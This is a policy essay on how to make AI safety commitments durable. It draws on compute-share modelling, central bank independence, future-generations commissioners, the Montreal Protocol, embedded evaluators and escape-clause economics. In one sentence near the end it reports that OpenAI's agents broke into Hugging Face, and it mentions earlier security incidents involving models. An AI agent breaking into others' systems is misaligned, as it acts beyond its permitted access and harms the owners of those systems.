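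The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* points out that the increase followed months of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Pandemic funding also rose after each scare and then shrank. The next general election must come before the spending plan ends, so a new government could reverse the increase before all the money is spent.

Some of the new support comes from AI companies. The government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury expects OpenAI and Anthropic to add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory can't save these credits for other purposes as it could a cash endowment, and it will depend partly on the donors' products.

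The American institute relies on yearly appropriations. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, its first year. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities, but did not close it.

A levy on developers could make such bodies less dependent on annual budgets. Charles Jones, the economist who modelled how much to spend on AI risk, has raised the idea of a tax on AI chips. A 0.5% levy on the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay its suppliers in the year after September 2026 would raise about $350 million, more than four times the British institute's planned yearly budget. The revenue would grow as developers bought more computing power. But if the money went into the general budget, or into a federal trust fund whose spending Congress had to approve each year, it could sit unused as the nuclear waste fees did.

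### A fixed share of computing power

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has since suggested reserving computing power instead, with minimum shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. A share of current computing power grows as the company adds capacity, unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge, which was tied to its 2023 capacity.

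Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks what share of computing power a regulator should set aside for safety research before anyone knows how well that research works. His model covers the period in which one company's AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company uses 50% of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

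The danger at any moment is

[h + k × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger of having a model at the current level, k is the danger that each step to a higher level adds, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Half of the usual learning continues without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share from 5% to 14.8% makes knowledge accumulate about 36% faster.

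The regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers can lose and delaying no stage of progress by more than 12 months. Gan tests 13 possibilities for how safety research works, including some where it is less productive than expected, some where its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models, and others where it also makes models more capable. He looks for the fixed shares with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares a fully informed regulator could choose.

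The answer depends partly on how computing power is used after the race to build better AI ends. If customers can use the computing power this frees, they lose more when the end of the race is delayed, so the model leaves more for capability research.

| Services customers may lose | Safety share | Capability research, if customers can use the freed power | Capability research, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
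| 11.5% | 14% to 14.5% | 50% | 41% |
| 34.5% | 27% to 30.5% | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| 69.1% | 41% to 41.5% | 36.5% | 21.5% |

In the ten cases where safety research doesn't improve capabilities, the fixed shares keep the risk within 0.3 percentage points of the risk under the informed choice. When safety research does improve capabilities, the gap reaches 5 to 8 points, because progress is faster and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could have required more safety research.

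This is weaker support for fixing a share in advance than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan assumes that the value of customer services grows with the square root of the computing power behind them. If customers may lose 11.5% of that value, they must keep about 0.885² × 45%, or 35.2%, of the computing power. With capability research at 50%, that leaves 14.8% for safety, close to the share in the table. If value were proportional to computing power, the same limit would leave only about 10%. Neither calculation uses any information about the danger, so the share mainly reflects how much service the regulator has already decided to give up.

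Low regret also doesn't mean the spending is worthwhile. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the 14.5% share lowers the risk of catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%. A regulator who knew this might prefer to stop development or to spend less on the research, but the model allows neither.

The regret figures compare fixed shares only with other fixed shares. In the main scenario, devoting a fixed 14.8% of computing power to safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A schedule that starts with more than a third and returns to 5% halfway through lowers it to 51% at the same cost to customers, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. A regulator could write such a schedule into law in advance, so a commitment doesn't have to be a constant share. If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the schedule lowers it to about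 14%.

Whether the computing power should come from customers or capability research is even less certain. In the model, capability research should contribute once it takes more than about 64% of the total, regardless of how much customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use.

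Regulators would also need to check what the computing power was used for. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but the estimate is based on approximate labels for one week. The company says it assesses its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Much safety research also makes models more useful, so a developer could meet a minimum share by relabelling work it already planned to do.

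## Do independent institutions keep long-term goals in force?

If a law reserves computing power for safety research, somebody has to keep checking how the developer uses it, even when the results are unwelcome. Governments often give this work to bodies whose members ministers can't easily dismiss. Independent central banks are the best-known success. Bodies that represent future generations have a worse record, and four of the eight in one comparison no longer exist. The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have no law of their own to protect them.

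### Why governments delegate inflation

Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain problem also arises in monetary policy. A government promises low inflation, and firms and unions agree wages on that basis. The government can then raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than firms and unions expected, which makes labour cheaper. Workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets high inflation and no extra jobs.

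Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In a simple version of the model, the banker chooses inflation, π, to make this sum as small as possible:

w × π² + (y − k)²

Here w is the weight the banker puts on inflation (society's own weight is 1), y is how far employment is above its sustainable level, and k is how far above that level the government would like it to be. Employment rises only when inflation is higher than people expected, or when a shock such as a change in oil prices moves employment. Since people expect the inflation the banker usually produces, average inflation settles at k/w. A shock moves employment by w/(1 + w) of the shock's size, and this share rises with w because a banker who cares more about inflation does less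 to cushion jobs.

The table assumes that k is 4 points and that a typical shock is 2 points. The loss, which is the average of π² + y², measures how much society dislikes the result.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches employment | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 4% | 50% | 18.0 |
| 2 | 2% | 67% | 6.2 |
| 7 | 0.6% | 88% | 3.5 |
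| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |

The best banker in this example puts a weight of about 7 on inflation. A banker who cares only about inflation does worse, because she lets every shock affect employment in full. Rogoff also concludes that the ideal weight is large but finite.

Changing the banker's target can work better than changing her priorities. Lars Svensson showed this in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995) for an economy in which unemployment doesn't persist from one year to the next. In the example, suppose the banker weighs inflation and unemployment as society does, but her target is four points below the inflation rate society wants. She would bring average inflation to the rate society wants and still cushion half of each shock, with a loss of 2.0.

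Both solutions assume the government leaves the banker alone. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, since a government tempted to break its promise on inflation will also be tempted to overrule or replace the banker. Delegation still helps if interfering with her is slower or more embarrassing than changing the policy would have been without delegation.

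### Did independence lower inflation?

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. The inflation figures, plotted in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, cover 1955 to 1988. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment, or made either more variable. Low inflation therefore seemed to come without the harm to employment that Rogoff's model predicts.

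Independence may not have caused the low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s had reason to want both stable prices and a central bank that politicians couldn't control. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation could also produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly says that studies of central bank independence may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation. It adds that scoring legal rules for independence involves judgement, and that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates.

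Later evidence is inconclusive. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no strongly independent central banks among 72 in the 1980s, but 28 among 96 in 2003. It finds that independence did much more to explain falling inflation in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. But a government determined to end inflation may also make its central bank independent, so some of the fall might have happened without independence.

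### Why AI risk is harder to delegate

Inflation suits delegation because statisticians measure it every month and a central bank can usually affect it within a year or two. If prices rise by 8% against a target of 2%, everyone can see that the bank has missed. Most people also want stable prices, so the bank mainly has to decide how to achieve them.

An agency responsible for preventing AI catastrophes would have no such record. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the agency has cut the yearly risk of a disaster from 3% to 1%, and a 50% chance that it has achieved nothing. Ten years without a disaster would raise our confidence that the agency works only from 50% to 55%, because ten such years were likely either way. A government that wanted to close the agency could say it was useless, and nobody could prove otherwise.

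Rogoff's point about the overzealous banker also applies to AI regulators. The public would blame a regulator for a disaster, but would rarely notice a medicine that came late because the regulator held back a model. A regulator that cared only about disasters would approve nothing, and voters would probably support a government that overruled it.

Narrower tasks are easier to delegate. An independent body can check whether a developer ran the required tests, whether a model can help an amateur make a known pathogen, or whether outsiders can steal its weights. The results come within weeks, and other experts can repeat much of the work. Legislators would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

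### Three voices for future generations

González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes agencies, which can make policy themselves, from watchdogs, which advise and monitor. Central banks are agencies. The bodies that Israel, Hungary and Wales created for future generations are watchdogs, although Israel's and Hungary's also had some power to delay decisions.

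*Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes all three. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) scores each out of 21, counting the features it had that could help it influence decisions, such as a right to propose laws.

| | Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | Hungary's ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Wales's commissioner, since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
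| Strongest power | Could delay a bill while preparing an opinion | Could suspend official decisions that harmed the environment | Public bodies must follow recommendations or explain why not |
| Yearly budget | 2 million shekels (about €400,000) | 160 million forints (under €1 million) | £1.6 million |
| Staff | Up to 4 | 35 | 27 |
| Term | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years |
| Rose's score | 15 | 19 | 12 |

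Israeli law required the chairs of parliamentary committees to give the commissioner reasonable time to study a bill, which was close to a temporary veto when the bill had a deadline. The only commissioner, a former judge named Shlomo Shoham, rarely used this power openly. *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, quotes him as saying that doing so "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". But to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools, he privately threatened to use it. Kopča's bachelor's thesis, *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (2024), credits the commission with 93 successful bills in five years, when an average member of parliament passed two or three, though the count doesn't distinguish small amendments from major reforms.

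Some members of parliament thought the commission cost too much and interfered in their work. By law, the Speaker could remove Shoham only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and needed a committee's consent, according to the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016). But when Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Speaker didn't appoint a successor, although the law called for one. The post stayed empty until parliament abolished it, in 2010 according to Rose and Hoffmann and in 2007 according to Kopča.

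Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, had much stronger powers. He could demand confidential information, enter sites where irreversible damage was imminent, and ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. Rose and Hoffmann credit him with preventing a change to a Budapest district's building plan that would have increased pollution. Electing or removing him required a two-thirds vote of parliament.

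In 2010, Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It adopted a new constitution, and in 2012 the ombudsman became a deputy to the general human-rights commissioner and needed the commissioner's agreement to use his main powers. Fülöp resigned that September. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page from AJBH, the office that absorbed his, attributes his departure to the merger. Rose and Hoffmann add that he had clashed with a wealthy supporter of the government.

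In the same reorganisation, Hungary ended its data-protection commissioner's term early. EU law protected that office's independence, so the European Commission took Hungary to court and won in 2014. By then a new authority had replaced the office, but the government had at least faced a legal consequence that it avoided in Fülöp's case.

The Welsh commissioner advises 56 public bodies and reviews their plans. Rose and Hoffmann report that the commissioner's advice led directly to stronger requirements for health bodies to plan for prevention, but Wales's auditor general found that the underlying law "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The deputy commissioner told Kopča that Welsh officials may be readier to talk because the commissioner can't punish them. She also said that the office had just lost a fifth of its staff after a budget cut, so a body can shrink even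 if it provokes little opposition.

### What separated survival from abolition

Rose compared these three offices with five others, in Britain, Canada, France and Malta, plus Hungary's downgraded deputy, which counts as a separate body. Governments dismantled four of the eight: the two strongest, in Israel and Hungary, and two of the weakest, France's council and Britain's Sustainable Development Commission. Rose concludes that a guardian is most likely to last if it has medium powers and a basis in an Act of parliament, and if it and the politicians depend on each other to some extent.

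The evidence for medium powers is limited. Two of the three bodies that were strong by Rose's definition disappeared, as did two of the five weak ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Legal basis shows a clearer pattern, since neither of the two bodies that weren't backed by an Act survived. All four of the bodies that disappeared did so around the time of a change of government. Labour led the Welsh government throughout the commissioner's first ten years, so the office's survival over that period is little evidence of how it would fare under a hostile government.

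Israel and Hungary both created a strong guardian for future generations when growth was low and unemployment high, although some philosophers had argued that short-sighted politicians would never do so. Keeping such a body was harder than creating it, perhaps because politicians who support future generations in principle can withdraw that support when a commissioner delays one of their own bills.

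Central banks have greater powers than any of these guardians and have mostly kept them. This may be partly because investors can sell a government's bonds the same day it attacks its central bank, which makes borrowing more expensive for the government. Future generations can't punish the politicians who ignore them. A safety body might therefore last longer if it also served people who could defend it now, such as insurers who rely on its tests.

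### An agreement that grew stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. These chemicals, then common in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. In 1990, the members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. In 2016, they extended the treaty to HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

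The treaty is easier to tighten than most agreements. Expert panels report on the science and on possible substitutes at least every four years, and the members can then speed up the timetable for any chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members is enough. The new timetable binds everyone without another round of ratification, so no single legislature can block it. Adding a new chemical is harder, because the change binds only countries that ratify it.

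The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and a fund helped poorer members pay to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted controls, but it supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It hoped to sell the substitutes, and a rule for everyone meant that rivals couldn't undercut it with CFCs.

Scientists can detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Air sampling can't detect a dangerous AI model, although counting advanced chips might expose a very large training run. There is also no safe substitute that does everything a more capable model would do. An AI agreement could more easily copy the voting rule,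 so that its members could raise testing standards without negotiating a new treaty.

### The AI safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department. No Act of Parliament created it, so a minister can change its mission or close it without a vote. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. The renamed institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. It kept its research on how people might lose control of AI.

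The institute has tested several leading models before release, but only because developers agreed. It can't demand access or stop a release. In November 2024, Kyle promised a law that would make such agreements binding and move the institute further from ministers' control. By autumn 2026, the government hadn't introduced that law.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, and also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. President Trump's order of June 2026 made government testing more prominent,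 but because the scheme is voluntary, testers gained no power to hold back a model.

Both institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them. But ministers, whose short horizons an independent body is supposed to correct, can rewrite the institutes' missions. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission also lacked its own Act and depended on ministers for money. It had about 60 staff when a new government abolished it in 2011, citing the need for savings. The AI institutes may be safer for now, because security incidents have made their expertise useful to ministers and the institutes have no power to obstruct anyone.

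Institutes that test AI models also depend on the companies that develop them. If an institute publishes a damaging report, the developer may be slower to hand over its next model. This gives the institute a reason to be tactful, even if its staff are honest and no minister interferes.

### Who can dismiss an embedded evaluator?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, who could see more than an outside institute does. With an employee's access, an evaluator could examine unreleased models, read plans for the next training run and hear staff discuss their worries with each other.

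Outside evaluators have less protection than the government's testers, because no law gives them a right to stay. The company decides whom to admit, what to show them and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement. Like the Israeli Speaker, it could let a contract expire and delay choosing a replacement, without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, which takes some of the choice away from managers, but this doesn't guarantee an evaluator a desk or access to the company's internal messages.

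Nuclear regulation offers a stronger model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at operating plants, where they can go almost anywhere and watch the work. Plant owners pay fees to the commission but can't choose or dismiss the inspectors. The commission moves inspectors between plants so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee.

Aircraft certification shows the danger of leaving this work to a company's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest and weakened the agency's oversight. Embedded AI evaluators would work for an organization other than the developer, but they would face some of the same pressure if the developer could end their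 access.

Amodei's proposed federal law would require developers to admit evaluators. To make the evaluators' position secure, the law would also have to require a public body to choose them and fill any vacancy by a fixed date. It would also have to let them report a danger to the government without the company's permission.

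## When does binding do harm?

Binding mechanisms do harm when they preserve a mistake, and rules for a technology that changes every few months will contain mistakes. For example, a law could make an evaluator almost impossible to dismiss but require her to run tests that no longer detect the main danger. In economic models of this problem, the best rules tend to leave some freedom, such as a required minimum that people may exceed or a limit that changes with new evidence.

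### What early rules get wrong

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or policing. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models. When ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, the Act hadn't yet passed, so legislators could still add those duties. If the EU had entrenched the 2021 draft, legislators would have needed a special majority to cover the models that now cause the most concern about catastrophe.

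Tests also go out of date. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its tests of biological knowledge had proved ambiguous. A law that locked in those tests might have held back harmless models while letting through one with dangerous abilities the tests didn't cover. Fixed rules can also protect incumbents, as critics of Amodei's plan have complained.

Stopping can also prevent people from learning what the danger is. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think such a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems haven't caused significant harm and we have learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their judgement about harm is now less secure. But researchers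 could hardly have studied how such agents behave without building them.

### Rules with a costly way out

An escape clause lets a government break its rule if it accepts a penalty. Suppose a regulator has promised to block any model that fails a safety test. A waiver would be worth 20 to the government in normal times, but 100 in a pandemic if the model speeds up vaccine research. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 50, the government will keep it in normal times and break it in the pandemic. With a penalty below 20, the government would break the promise even in normal times, and with one above 100, it would keep the promise even in the pandemic.

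The same reasoning applies to Rogoff's conservative central banker, who does too little to protect jobs after a severe shock. If the government can dismiss her but is penalized for doing so, it will dismiss her only when the shock is extreme. She knows this, so she does what the government wants in those cases and keeps inflation low the rest of the time.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a government suffers for breaking a promise when an audience notices and can punish it. Voters notice when a minister dismisses a central banker, because it makes the front pages. But millions of voters can't coordinate on a long list of acceptable excuses. Specialists can judge whether an exception was justified, though they have less power to punish. A safety promise therefore has to be simple if voters are to enforce it, and one with many exceptions depends on a small expert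 audience.

Expectations can also make an escape clause fail. If developers expect waivers and so prepare less for the test, more models will narrowly fail, and the value of a waiver in normal times might rise from 20 to 60. The government will then grant it, although it would have kept its promise if developers had believed it. Making the government lose more by breaking its promise would prevent this, but it may also stop the government from promising anything. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives what policymakers lose by breaking a promise as a key reason they avoid strong commitments.

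### A minimum with freedom above it

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask how a present-biased person should restrict her later choice of how to divide a sum between spending, c, and saving, k. Before she chooses, she will learn how badly she needs to spend, θ, which nobody else can check. When she sets the restrictions, she wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the value to her of spending and saving. When she chooses, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1.

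Her later self therefore spends as her earlier self would if the need were θ/β rather than θ. With a β of 0.7, she spends on a need of 1.2 as if it were about 1.7. If real needs never exceed 1.5, none would justify that much spending, so she can forbid it without losing any useful freedom.

The table applies their formulas to £100. It assumes that needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely and that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much money.

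| Need for money now | Saving she would choose in advance | Saving if she is free | Saving under the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £67 | £58 | £58 |
| 1.0 | £50 | £41 | £46 |
| 1.5 | £40 | £32 | £46 |

The best minimum is about £46. It makes her save too much when her need is greatest, but a lower minimum would let her overspend in too many other cases.

*Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, by Ambrus and Egorov, later corrected two of the original paper's results. It showed that the best arrangement can require even the person with the greatest need to waste some money, which discourages people with weaker reasons from claiming the same treatment. This works like a costly escape clause. Halac and Yared apply a similar model to the budgets of present-biased governments, since no constitution can prescribe a response to every shock.

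A safety standard of this kind would set a minimum, such as a share of computing power for safety research, and let developers do more. For the result to carry over, several things must hold:

- The bias must run in a known direction. Developers in a race probably do too little for safety, but an overcautious regulator would need a maximum instead.
- The developer must know something the regulator can't verify, such as how urgently customers need a release. If the regulator could verify an emergency, it could write an exception into the rule.
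- Taxes and subsidies must be unavailable or impractical. Amador and colleagues note that governments use charges as well as limits against pollution.
- Strong reasons for an exception mustn't become rare too abruptly. With a β of 0.7, each 1% rise in need may make that level of need at most about 4.3% less common. Otherwise a more complicated rule does better than a simple minimum.
- Legitimate reasons must have an upper limit. Without one, it can be best to leave the decision-maker completely free.

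The last condition matters because developers' most common excuse, that a reckless rival is about to cause a catastrophe, would be an extremely strong reason if it were true. Another weak point is that safety is harder to measure than savings. A developer can meet a minimum for computing power or testing without making its models much safer.

### How fast to adopt what we can't undo

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Twenty years without a disaster lower that chance to about 8%,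 and forty lower it to about 3%.

Society should therefore start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output, with a 50% chance that the industry couldn't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

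Faster progress is a reason for slower adoption because a more powerful technology would do more damage. It also makes the loss from delay relatively smaller. When growth nearly cancels out the 4% discount rate used here, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so losing a few early years matters little compared with a permanent disaster.

Firms adopt too soon in this model because they count only the damage they will suffer. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry. If that is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date.

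Their model is a poor guide to exact dates, and they urge caution about its conclusions. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely the technology is used. If people learn about the danger by using the technology, it may be better to experiment early in a few industries.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both by waiting and by doing. They recommend a speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. A company that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm, wants to take too much risk. If even this company goes slower than the cap, it has probably seen a reason to wait, and its caution helps everyone. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows.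 Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

The speed limit is also time-consistent, because the regulator would choose the same limit again at every date. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule with the same worst-case guarantee is time-consistent. This answers Kydland and Prescott's problem, but the regulator in the model shares society's values and discounts at a constant rate. A successor who was present-biased or close to the industry would still want to raise the limit.

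### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Governments that want to stay flexible may prefer to begin with a light rule and tighten it later. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how this can go wrong in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety, and a specialist, such as a medical software firm, adapts it and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

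The table shows a simple case in which revenue equals the product's final level of safety, the companies split that revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
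| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the weak rule, the developer can stop working on safety because the law makes the specialist reach 0.4 anyway. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies but has no reason to go further. The final product is a fifth less safe than it would have been with no rule.

The stronger rule makes both companies better off. Each receives only half of the revenue its own safety work brings in, so each does too little. Both would gain if they each did more, but without a rule neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire. They also prove that both companies are better off when each is required to do at least slightly more safety work than it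 would without regulation.

The second result depends on customers paying for safety. They may do so for a medical product that gives fewer wrong answers, but they have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt strangers. Companies would then lose money under a strict rule and lobby against it.

### Who is tying whose hands?

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He proposed that every law expire after 19 years, by which time half of the adults alive when it passed would have died. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits from earlier ones, and that laws that kept expiring would leave people unsure of their rights.

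Jefferson's objection applies strongly to AI, because voters in the 2040s will know far more about the technology than we do and will have had no say in rules we write now. A temporary majority can also abuse entrenchment. Viktor Orbán's coalition used its two-thirds majority in Hungary to put matters such as family policy and pensions under laws that only another two-thirds majority could change. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that this would make later elections matter less.

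Defenders of binding commitments usually reply that irreversible harm constrains later generations more than any law does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way about emissions in its 2021 climate decision. A parliament in 2045 could repeal a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it couldn't recall weights that thousands of people had already copied.

This reply supports entrenching a ban on an irreversible step if the ban reduces the danger, but it gives no reason to entrench a particular test or reporting form. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a ban delays a medicine, a patient who dies waiting for it can't benefit when a later parliament lifts the ban.

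### Rules that can change

Scheduled reviews keep a rule in force while requiring officials to reconsider it. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its air-quality standards every five years. But officials can miss the deadline. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't tighten it until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth of its old level after a court had ordered it to complete a review.

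A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This answers Jefferson's objection, but it also lets good rules lapse through inaction. America's programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Conversely, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

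A trigger applies stricter duties once a model reaches a certain level. Anthropic based its triggers directly on dangerous abilities, which made them hard to interpret. The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Training compute is easier to check but tracks danger less closely. DeepSeek's V3 matched leading models on many tests in December 2024, although its published figures imply only about 3 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission can correct the trigger without rewriting the Act, either by designating models below the threshold as systemic risks or by changing the threshold.

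Some rules are easy to tighten and hard to loosen, like the Montreal Protocol's timetables. Since 1987, federal law has forbidden the US Energy Department to weaken its efficiency standards for household appliances. In 2004, a court used this law to stop the Bush administration from lowering the standard for air conditioners. But in 2020, the Trump administration created a new class of fast dishwashers that had no limit. An AI developer could similarly argue that its newest system belonged to a category the rules didn't cover. A rule that is hard to loosen also makes it hard to correct a standard that was too strict from the start.

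An expiry date is the riskiest of these designs when harms are irreversible, because protection ends if legislators do nothing. A scheduled review is safer, but the old rule can stay in place long after it has become too weak, as happened with the lead standard. One remedy would be to set in advance a stricter limit that takes effect if officials miss the review deadline. Developers would then have a reason to press for the review, and officials could still relax the limit by publishing evidence that it was unnecessary.
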